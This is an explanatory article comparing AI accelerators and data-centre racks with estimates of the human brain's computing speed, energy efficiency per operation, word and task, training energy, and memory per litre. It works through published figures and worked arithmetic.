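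| Accelerator | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.9 × 10¹² | – | – | – |
| P100 (2016) | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹³ | – | – |
| V100 (2017) | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| H100 (2022) | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | – |
| B200 (2024) | 6.2 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁶ |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |

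By 2016, a single chip had passed the lowest estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹³ operations per second. The V100 passed Byrnes's upper bound of 10¹⁴ in 2017. Single chips passed Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ in 2022 using 8-bit numbers and in 2024 using 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia also sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, which began moving into full production in May (Nvidia, 2026). Each rack does 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ on 4-bit numbers. The next table shows how much of this hardware it takes to pass each estimate.

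| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | With 16-bit numbers | With 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound; Moravec (1998) | 10¹⁴ | one chip | one chip |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | one chip | one chip |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | one rack | one chip |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | one rack | one rack |
| Top of Grace's range | 3 × 10¹⁷ | two racks | one rack |
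| Kurzweil (2005), every neuron in detail | 10¹⁹ | 35 racks | four racks |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | 2 × 10²¹ | 500,000 chips | 57,000 chips |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | out of reach | out of reach |

No single rack exceeds the last three figures. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, which would do 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That is more than the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thinks a computer is unlikely to need, but less than the scaled-up result from Beniaguev and colleagues. Two existing sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together just reach that result. They have the combined computing power of about 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). At 16 bits, that is about 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

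It is hard to say which column gives the fair comparison. Four bits is close to the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found in a synapse's strength, so four might be enough for a program that mainly adds up synaptic inputs. A program that follows each neuron's voltage through thousands of small time steps would probably need more bits, because rounding errors build up.

### Where the speed came from

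Until about 2005, engineers could make chips faster without increasing their power use by shrinking the transistors. Robert Dennard of IBM described the method, now called Dennard scaling, in the early 1970s. With each new generation of chips, engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor by 30%, which halved its area. The smaller transistor also switched in 30% less time, so the chip's clock, the signal that paces its steps, could run 1.4 times as fast.

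Engineers lowered the voltage by 30% as well. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge held per volt. Cutting both by 30% leaves 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34, of the original energy. A chip of the same area then has twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, but uses about the same power as before (2 × 1.4 × 0.34 ≈ 1).

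This stopped working because transistors leak some current even when they are off. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and to keep it fast, designers had to lower the threshold along with the supply voltage. But the leak grows exponentially as the threshold falls. By the mid-2000s leakage accounted for a large part of a chip's power, so designers could no longer lower the voltage much. If the voltage stays the same, the next shrink multiplies power by 2 × 1.4 × 0.7 ≈ 2, and the chip soon produces more heat than cooling can remove.

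Designers therefore stopped raising clock rates and used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. LineShine's processors run at only 1.55 gigahertz, or 1.55 billion cycles a second. The machine reaches its speed with 13.8 million processor cores, each able to do 128 operations per cycle.

Accelerators take this further by doing many operations with one instruction. Dally explains that on an early graphics processor, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs took about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the multiplication and addition themselves took only 1.5. In 2017 the V100 introduced an instruction that multiplies two small tables of numbers. It does 128 operations for about 110 picojoules and needs only one fetch.

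The remaining large gain came from using shorter numbers. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter.

Dally credits Nvidia's chips with a 5,000-fold gain between 2012 and the Blackwell generation, to which the B200 belongs. Because the causes multiply one another, it helps to count them in doublings. A 5,000-fold gain is about 12.3 doublings:

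- Shorter numbers gave 5 doublings (a factor of 32).
- More complex instructions gave about 3.7 (a factor of 13).
- Better manufacturing, including smaller transistors, gave 1.6 (a factor of 3).
- Skipping multiplications by zero gave 1.
- Putting two large pieces of silicon in one package and calling it one chip gave 1.

By this count, about 40% of the growth came from a change of precision. The share has been higher lately. From the H100 to Rubin, speed in the shortest format rose 17.5-fold but speed on 16-bit numbers rose only fourfold, so about half the doublings came from the shorter format. Over a longer period, Epoch AI also attributes about half of the improvement to short formats and the specialised circuits that use them. It estimates that at a fixed precision of 16 bits, accelerators have become 36% faster each year, doubling in speed every 2.3 years.

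Neural networks do gain speed from lower precision, because they tolerate coarse numbers well. Dally says that careful choice of range and scale makes Nvidia's 4-bit format about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit one. But other work doesn't benefit in the same way. On 64-bit numbers, the Rubin rack does 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about a thousandth of its 4-bit speed and about a thousandth of LineShine's speed. Designers can also halve the number of bits only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1.

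### Peak and achieved speed

The accelerator figures are peak speeds, which assume that every arithmetic unit has work in every cycle. Real programs fall short of this, some by a little and some by a factor of 100.

LineShine reached 80% of its peak speed on High Performance Linpack, the standard test, according to TOP500 (2026), the organisation that ranks supercomputers. Linpack solves a huge set of equations in which nearly all the numbers are nonzero, so the processor can use each number many times after fetching it. A second test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark, solves equations in which most of the numbers are zero. The processor uses each number it fetches only a few times, then waits for more. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine leads with 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 1% of its Linpack result. Japan's older Fugaku has about a third of Frontier's speed on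 Linpack but is faster than Frontier on HPCG.

Running a language model for a single user resembles the second test, because the machine uses most of the weights it fetches only once for each piece of text. A Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes per second from its memory, or about 3.8 × 10¹³ weights of four bits each. With one multiplication and one addition per weight, it performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is about 0.2% of its peak and slightly below Byrnes's upper bound for the brain. To keep the chip fully busy, the program has to use each weight about 450 times per fetch. Companies get closer to this by batching, or serving many users at once with the same weights. This raises the total operations per second but doesn't give any one user a faster answer.

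The same limit would apply to a program that imitates synapses one by one, since each synaptic event needs its own weight. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ such events per second. One Rubin chip could fetch enough weights for the low end of that range. A rack, at 2.8 × 10¹⁵ weights per second, could keep up with the high end if it could hold all the weights and read them in long runs instead of scattered ones. So if memory speed is the limit, matching the brain's raw speed would take between one chip and one rack, even if each event takes only one FLOP. Carlsmith warns that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in AI or in brain simulation. Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses of a simulated brain, so his program had to recompute the brain's anatomy at every time step.

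### How fast each part works

Computers have a much clearer lead in the speed of their individual parts, which can be compared without estimating the brain's total speed. A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while LineShine's processors run at 1.55 billion cycles a second, over a million times as many. Madhavan notes that the visual system can respond to an image in as little as 100 milliseconds. In that time, a neuron can fire at most about 100 times, while the processor completes 155 million cycles.

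Much of this lead disappears by the time a language model produces an answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Dally puts the lower end for Blackwell chips at 250 tokens per second for each user, and the goal at 2,500 to 5,000. At 250 tokens per second, the model writes about 190 words per second, roughly 75 times as fast as people speak, which is about 2.5 words per second.

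A computer's parts are more than a million times faster than the brain's, but its output is less than 100 times faster. For each token, signals have to pass through all the layers of the network in order, and in large models, results also have to move between chips. The model normally can't start the next token until the last one is complete. At 250 tokens per second, each token takes four milliseconds, or several million clock cycles.

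Models that reason before answering lose more of their speed advantage because they write long working notes first. Nvidia says AI agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as older applications. At 250 tokens per second, a model takes 40 seconds to write 10,000 tokens of notes, and a person may answer an easy question in that time. The model is still much faster on a task that would take a person hours.

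### What parity brought

Nothing in particular happened when computers reached the brain's estimated speed. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and were used for physics and weather research. The present boom in AI started four years later with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. Together the cards did about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a third of even the lowest estimate for the brain.

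Dally argues that computing power was nonetheless what had been missing, because the algorithms dated from the 1980s and large collections of images from the 2000s. That fits Moravec's side of his dispute with McCarthy, since AlexNet's graphics cards were about three million times faster than the machines McCarthy thought sufficient. But this doesn't make the brain's speed a threshold for AI. Kurzweil himself called the hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and AlexNet suggests that some tasks need much less.

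Most of the speed that followed went into training. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. By Dally's figures, the computing used to train a leading model grew 10 million-fold from 2012 to 2024, with a factor of 5,000 coming from faster chips and a factor of 2,000 from using more of them. In 1998 Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to build one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Companies now spend far more than that on AI, which is why computers passed most estimates of the brain's speed by such a wide margin.

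Hardware has not met the second half of Moravec's forecast, which concerned memory. He observed that useful computers tend to have about one byte of memory for each instruction they can do per second, and he credited the brain with 10¹⁴ bytes to go with its 10¹⁴ operations per second. The RTX 4090 reaches that speed but has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about a four-thousandth of his figure for the brain.

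## How close are computers to the brain in work done per watt?

A rack of 72 Rubin chips is faster than most estimates of the brain's speed, but it needs far more power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts each chip at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so the chips in one rack draw as much power as 6,500 to 8,300 brains. How close computers are to the brain in energy efficiency depends on the unit of work. The brain probably still uses less energy per operation, but computers have caught up in energy used per word of ordinary text.

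### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's efficiency from its synapses, its average firing rate and its power:

synaptic events per joule = synapses × impulses per second at each synapse ÷ watts

If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each receives 0.7 impulses per second, it has 7 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 trillion events per joule. With 10¹⁵ synapses, it would be 35 trillion. Each event therefore uses between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules, including its share of the brain's upkeep.

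The firing rate matters as much as the number of synapses. The brain's power is fixed at 20 watts, so a lower rate means fewer events per joule. At 0.1 impulses per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the figure would be only 0.5 to 5 trillion.

Olin-Ammentorp compared his estimate with a survey of 170 AI accelerators. Most did fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Some came close to or passed that figure, particularly those using 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers.

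For newer chips, we can divide the peak speeds in the previous section by the chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for the H100 and, according to Sharma, about 1,000 watts for the B200.

| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.9 | – |
| B200 (2024) | 2.2 | 4.5 | about 10 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.7 to 2.2 | 8 to 10 | 15 to 19 |

*Trillions of operations per joule at peak speed. The brain's range is 3.5 to 35.*

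None of these chips reaches the brain's range on 16-bit numbers. The B200 enters it on 8-bit numbers, and Rubin is near the middle of it on 4-bit numbers. Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 on 16-bit numbers, because its power use rose about as much as its speed.

Sharma estimates that the brain is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude (about 30 to 3,000 times) more energy-efficient than current AI hardware. The underlying figures imply a slightly larger gap. Sharma estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ per joule, and that AI hardware performs 10¹² per joule, which would make the brain 50 to 5,000 times as efficient.

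Sharma and Olin-Ammentorp disagree partly about the brain. Sharma's range is 14 to 140 times the number of synaptic events. Sharma says the low end counts only impulses that cross synapses, but at 0.7 impulses per second, even 10¹⁵ synapses would pass only 7 × 10¹⁴ impulses per second. The higher figures also include dendrites, slow chemical signals and glia, which may need little extra computing.

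The rest of the disagreement is about the computer. Sharma uses sustained output, which accounts for moving data, network traffic, cooling and time when the arithmetic units are idle. This is the fairer choice, because the brain's 0.7 impulses per second is also an average over real activity. If every neuron fired at its maximum rate, the brain would have over 1,000 times as many synaptic events per second, so comparing a chip's peak with a brain's average favours the chip.

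Measurements suggest that Sharma's figure for sustained output may even be too high. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 AI models on H100 and B200 chips. Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, used as little as 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on a B200. At two operations per weight, it does 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. If we ignore the work of reading the prompt, that is about 0.42 trillion operations per joule, a fifth of the chip's 16-bit peak.

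The next table compares Rubin's 4-bit peak, taken as 17 trillion operations per joule, and this measured result with several estimates of the brain.

| Brain estimate | Operations per joule | Against Rubin's peak | Against Qwen 3 32B as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events, 10¹⁴ synapses | 3.5 trillion | chip 5 times ahead | brain 8 times ahead |
| Byrnes's upper bound, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 5 trillion | chip 3 times ahead | brain 12 times ahead |
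| Synaptic events, 10¹⁵ synapses | 35 trillion | brain 2 times ahead | brain 80 times ahead |
| Carlsmith's central figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 50 trillion | brain 3 times ahead | brain 120 times ahead |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5,000 trillion | brain 300 times ahead | brain 12,000 times ahead |

Chips therefore match the brain in energy per operation only if the estimate of the brain's computing power is low and the chip is running near its peak on very low-precision numbers. In practice, chips running language models still do less work per watt than even the low estimates for the brain.

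### Energy per word

People talk at about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or about 6 joules per word. Most people speak 100 to 300 words a minute, so the range is 4 to 12 joules per word.

Olin-Ammentorp compared the brain's energy use per word with that of 12 language models on Nvidia accelerators, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used clearly less. Qwen 3 32B, for example, uses 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure.

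Computers can use less energy than the brain per word, even though they use more per operation, because a language model does far fewer operations for each word. At 200 words a minute, a word takes 0.3 seconds, and the brain has 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events in that time. Qwen 3 32B does about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per word, which is 160 to 1,600 times fewer, so it uses less energy per word even though each operation takes 8 to 80 times as much energy as a synaptic event.

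The computer's lead shrinks when the model is larger and more of the energy is counted. Those measurements cover only the accelerators, and the leading chatbots probably use larger models than Qwen 3 32B. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates the energy for models with more than 200 billion weights, including the whole server and the data centre's cooling. The median was 0.31 watt-hours per query on H100s, for answers with a median length of 300 tokens, or about 3.7 joules per token. That is 7.4 joules per word at two tokens per word, or 5 joules at the more usual three-quarters of a word per token. By this estimate, a large model on 2022 chips used about as much energy per word as the brain of a person talking.

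Speech may be a poor measure of thought. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that his comparison treats language as a necessary basis for effective thinking. In its defence, he cites research that people handle only about ten bits of information per second in many tasks, including playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube, so speech is not unusually slow. But people often think for a long time before they produce any words. Someone who takes an hour to write 500 words uses 144 joules of brain energy per word.

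Models that reason before answering also use extra energy that is easy to overlook. Chung and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B with reasoning turned off for ordinary conversation and turned on for hard problems. The average reply grew from 627 tokens to 7,035, and the energy per token doubled because long replies take up memory that could otherwise serve more users. Together, these changes raised the energy per reply from 95 joules to 2,192. A brain uses 95 joules in about five seconds and 2,192 in just under two minutes.

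Another objection is that a person who is talking is also seeing, hearing, balancing and breathing. If we count only the extra watt that active thought requires, the brain uses 0.3 joules per word, the same as Qwen 3 32B. If we count the whole body's 100 watts, a person uses 30 joules per word. Computers therefore clearly use less energy per word than people only if we count at least the whole brain's power.

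### One user or many

The figure for Qwen 3 32B also depends on batching. On the B200, the model was writing replies to up to 512 users at once, who shared the energy cost of fetching its weights from memory. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

E(b) = (mb + k) / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch. At each step, the machine uses k joules regardless of b, mainly to fetch weights, plus m joules for each request. The formula can also be written as m + k/b, so a larger batch reduces the shared energy per token but not the m joules used for each request.

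If m is 0.8 joules and k is 9 joules, each token takes (0.8 × 1 + 9) / 1 = 9.8 joules with one user. With 64 users, it takes (0.8 × 64 + 9) / 64 = 0.94 joules, about a tenth as much.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word, at two tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 512 | 0.82 | 1.6 |

In this example, the computer uses three times as much energy per word as the brain when it serves one person, the same amount when it serves four at once, and less than a third as much when it serves 64. Serving more than 64 at once saves very little additional energy per word.

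Measurements show a similar penalty for serving one person at a time. For *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran several models on a server with eight H100s, one request at a time. Energy use ranged from 9.8 joules per token, for a model that uses 12 billion of its weights for each token, to 33 joules for one that uses 70 billion. On average, this was 6.6 times as much as when the server was full, because the server worked at about an eleventh of its usual speed but still drew two-thirds of its usual power. At 33 joules per token, a word takes 66 joules, 11 times the brain's figure.

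This also explains why early estimates of AI's energy use were so high. Oviedo and colleagues found that published figures based on unbatched tests were 4 to 20 times too high for large commercial services. One such test of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave about 1 watt-hour per query. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that the same model uses 0.09 watt-hours per query under normal commercial conditions.

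Short numbers also save less energy when there are few users. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. This is because converting the numbers takes extra work, and small batches involve too little arithmetic to benefit from the chip's higher 8-bit speed. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, the 8-bit versions used a median of 11% less energy.

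Batching has limits even when there are plenty of users. Larger batches make each person wait longer for the next token. Also, m isn't constant, because a model keeps a record of each conversation that grows with every token it reads or writes. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured the energy saved per token when the batch grew from one request to 16. With about 500 tokens of earlier text, energy per token fell by a factor of 6.3, but with about 4,000 it fell by a factor of only 1.2. The model wrote ten tokens in each test, so with the longer text nearly all the energy was used for reading, and users could not share that energy.

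A brain doesn't have to fetch weights from memory, so it works efficiently while serving only one person. A robot or private computer that runs a large model for its owner alone uses more energy per word than one that batches many jobs together, unless the owner has many jobs to run at once. The finding that computers use less energy per word therefore applies mainly to large data centres with many customers.

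### Energy per finished task

People usually want an answer or a working program, however many words it takes. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses for different tasks and adjusted them to cover the server and the data centre's overhead. The next table converts four of the results into how long a brain or a whole body could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy | 20-watt brain | 100-watt body |
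|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

The computer uses less energy than a brain if a person would need longer than the time in the third column. A short chat answer takes about as much energy as a brain uses in the minute or two a person needs to say a few hundred words. If the person had to write the words or look up the facts first, they would take longer and the computer would use less energy. A reasoning model uses less energy than a brain on a problem that takes a person an hour, but more on one that takes five minutes.

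The chat figure is the most reliable, because five estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or similar large services range only from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. But it may go out of date quickly. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* reports that the energy for a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year, far faster than chips improve.

The figure for coding agents is much less certain. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Bahi's 150 watt-hours comes from one person's data. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own use of Anthropic's Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts set off about 14,000 calls to the model and used 3.2 billion tokens. The model wrote only 0.4% of those tokens, and about 96% were earlier material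 that the agent reread at each step.

Hausfather had exact token counts but had to guess the energy per token, because no company has published measurements for its leading agents. Rereading a stored token takes less energy than processing a new one, and he assumed 10% as much, with a range of 1% to 25%. His estimate of 150 watt-hours per prompt could therefore be from 60 to 290. Usage also varies widely. Another developer, Simon Couch, estimated 41 watt-hours for a typical session of many prompts, while Hausfather's used about 600.

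If an agent used 150 watt-hours on a prompt that replaced a programmer's eight-hour day of work, it would use about as much energy as the programmer's brain, which uses 160 watt-hours in that time. It would use less than a fifth as much as the programmer's whole body. If the same prompt replaced only an hour of work, the agent would use more energy than the programmer's brain or whole body would in that hour.

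Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because both people and models take the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Yang and Armour measured the energy that open models used per correct answer. For models that scored at least 80%, it ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours, counting only the accelerators. Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, and a brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A contestant who solves all 15 therefore uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer, and one who solves five uses 12. The most efficient model used less energy per correct answer than a contestant with a perfect score, while the least efficient used about four times as much as a contestant who solved five problems.

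The wide range shows that efficiency depends heavily on the model. Across their full set of tests, Yang and Armour found that some models used up to 27 times as much energy as another that scored at least as well. Switching on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average but raised scores by a median of only 4.5 points out of 100, and scores fell in eight of 44 cases.

Failed attempts also use energy, so *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) argues that a fair measure should divide all the energy used by the number of successes. In its tests, the model Mistral Small 24B finished every job but got only 76% of them right, so dividing by finished jobs instead of correct ones understated the energy per success by about a quarter. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small coding agent on a consumer device used about 3 watt-hours per failed software task, enough to run a brain for nine minutes.

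Savings per operation don't always carry over to finished tasks either. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a model on a database query about a company's sales. The 4-bit version used less energy per token but more per completed task. Rubin's advantage in useful work may therefore be smaller than its lead on very short numbers.

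### Energy per skill learned

The comparisons so far leave out the energy it takes to learn. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy used to train a model of 10 billion weights with that of 25 years of human life. Training the largest models in his comparison took thousands of megawatt-hours, equivalent to dozens of human upbringings or more.

He considers the difference in efficiency extreme, because a brain has at least 10,000 times as many synapses as the 10-billion-weight model has weights. He admits that the comparison may exaggerate the brain's advantage, since it treats every synapse as taking part in all learning, while the brain changes only the regions involved in a particular experience. Standard AI training adjusts all the weights repeatedly, and researchers have not found a method that is as selective as the brain's and works as well as standard training.

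More recent models need far more energy. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the final training run for xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is enough to raise 160 Americans to the age of 25, counting all the energy they use and not only their food. At three AI companies for which Epoch AI has figures, including OpenAI, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took enough energy to raise more than 640 Americans to that age.

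In the longer version of his remark about training a human, quoted by Gizmodo, Sam Altman also counted the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived toward the human's energy use. But language models learn from what those people wrote, so that energy belongs on both sides of the comparison.

A stronger reply is that many users share the energy used to develop one model. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a model that took 640 upbringings' worth of energy to develop had that many users, it would have used less than one upbringing's worth per million users. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for developing the model. That is about twice the usual estimates for the answer alone, so development doesn't change the comparison much for a popular service.

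Spreading the energy used in training across users works less well for knowledge that only a few people need. A hospital that wants a model to learn its own procedures cannot divide the energy for retraining among a billion users, while a new member of staff can learn them on the job. Developers can avoid retraining by putting the procedures in the prompt, but the model then has to reread them at every step, as Hausfather's agents did with their own earlier work.

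## Why is matching the brain's size harder than matching its speed?

Adding more chips increases total speed, so enough of them will exceed any reasonable estimate of the brain's speed. But each chip also takes up space, so adding more doesn't increase the amount of computation per litre.

In practice, work per litre even falls as a site grows, because connected machines need equipment that a single machine doesn't. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a set of data centre designs from a server maker, allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling in each rack of 72 Rubin chips. A group of 16 such racks has a power budget of 5 megawatts, or about 312 kilowatts per rack. The extra 85 kilowatts or so per rack can power storage, networks and cooling equipment outside the racks, all of which take up space too.

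Spreading a computer over a larger space adds little delay. According to Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, signals travel through a wire at about half the speed of light and through an axon at no more than 100 metres per second. In the millisecond that the fastest impulse takes to cross 10 centimetres of brain, an electrical signal could travel 150 kilometres. Switches make real networks slower. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe the delay in sending many small messages between chips as one of the two main obstacles to fast answers from language models. Even so, a signal can cross a machine that fills a building in much less time than it takes to cross a brain. Distance is a bigger problem for the machine's energy use than for its speed.

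### One rack beside one brain

GIGABYTE is one of the companies that build Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips. Its product page, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, gives the rack's outer dimensions as 1,200 × 600 × 2,300 millimetres, which is 1,656 litres, or the volume of about 1,270 brains. Supermicro's figure of 227 kilowatts is a cooling allowance, not a measurement, but NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives a similar 225 kilowatts for a different rack with 64 Rubin chips.

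Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The rack holds 20.7 terabytes of it. The rack's ordinary processors have up to 54 terabytes of slower memory, and NVIDIA counts the two together as 75 terabytes of fast memory.

| | Whole rack | Rack, per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 227,000 W | 137 W |
| Operations per second, 4-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
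| Operations per second, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fast memory | 75 terabytes | 45 gigabytes |
| HBM bandwidth (data read per second) | 1,400 terabytes | 0.85 terabytes |

The operations and bandwidth come from NVIDIA. GIGABYTE lists 1,580 terabytes per second, but a difference of 13% is too small to matter here.

The next table uses the bottom, centre and top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's arithmetic (10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s). Its memory figures are Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes for learned information, then the 59 and 590 terabytes that synapses might hold. Each synaptic event needs its own weight, so the last row compares the number of weights the rack can read per second with the number of synaptic events per second in a brain, taken as 10¹³, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. That row assumes four bits per weight.

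| Per litre | Rack | Brain, low | Brain, central | Brain, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 7.7 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory | 45 gigabytes | 77 gigabytes | 45 terabytes | 450 terabytes |
| Weights read per second | 1.7 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹³ | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Per litre, the rack falls short of the brain mostly in memory. On the central estimates, it holds a thousandth as much memory and reads a forty-fifth as many weights, but does twice as much 4-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, it is behind in arithmetic too, by a factor of four or five. That conclusion depends on counting synapses to estimate the brain's memory. If a mind needs only Byrnes's 100 gigabytes, the rack is within a factor of two of the brain in memory. And if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the rack is also behind in 4-bit arithmetic, by a factor of 50.

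The memory chips themselves take up little space. An HBM stack is roughly a centimetre square and less than a millimetre thick, so its volume is about a tenth of a cubic centimetre. Each Rubin chip has eight stacks, which makes 576 in the rack. Together they would fill about 60 cubic centimetres, less than a twentieth of the volume of a brain, and they hold 20.7 terabytes. That is roughly 350 terabytes per litre, which is within the brain's range of 45 to 450.

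So memory takes up very little of the rack's volume. The 18 compute trays fill only about a third of the rack's height. Power supplies fill another 12 slots of the same size, and the network switches, cables and coolant pipes take up room too. A machine with as much memory as the rack could be far smaller if engineers could pack the chips tightly and still get data and power in and heat out.

### What it costs to move a bit

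A chip sends a bit along a wire by changing the wire's voltage. The wire and the metal around it hold electric charge, and the chip has to add or remove that charge before the circuit at the far end can read the new value. As with a transistor, the energy is roughly the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance is proportional to length, so a wire twice as long uses twice as much energy per bit. If a millimetre of wire has a capacitance of 100 femtofarads and the chip runs at one volt, each change takes about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per millimetre.

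Cannell uses this figure of 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre to estimate what it would cost to run a network the size of a brain on an accelerator:

1. With 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and about five bits each, the weights come to 10¹⁵ bits.
2. The memory sits about 3 centimetres from the arithmetic units, so moving one bit takes 30 × 100 femtojoules, or 3 picojoules.
3. Fetching every weight once takes 10¹⁵ × 3 picojoules, or 3,000 joules.
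4. Doing so 100 times a second takes 300,000 watts.

That is 15,000 times the brain's power, not counting any arithmetic. Recent hardware supports the second step. Ma and Patterson list an HBM4 stack, the type of memory in Rubin, as using 40 watts while reading 1,638 gigabytes per second, which also works out to 3 picojoules per bit.

The fourth step is much more questionable, because it assumes that the machine fetches every weight whether or not an impulse has arrived. Cannell himself estimates that the average synapse has one event every two seconds. A machine that fetched only the weights it needed would move 10¹⁴ of them a second, which at five bits each would take about 1,500 watts. That would be 75 times the brain's power use instead of 15,000 times.

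This saving is hard to get with present memory. HBM delivers at least 32 bytes, or 256 bits, at a time. If the needed weights are scattered, the machine fetches about 50 times as much data as it uses, and the power rises again to 77 kilowatts. A program could avoid much of this waste by storing all of a neuron's outgoing weights side by side, so that each impulse needs only one long read. But it would then have to deliver the results to thousands of scattered receiving neurons, which also requires moving data.

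Batching would spread the cost of each fetch, but a machine that runs one mind for one owner has nobody to share with.

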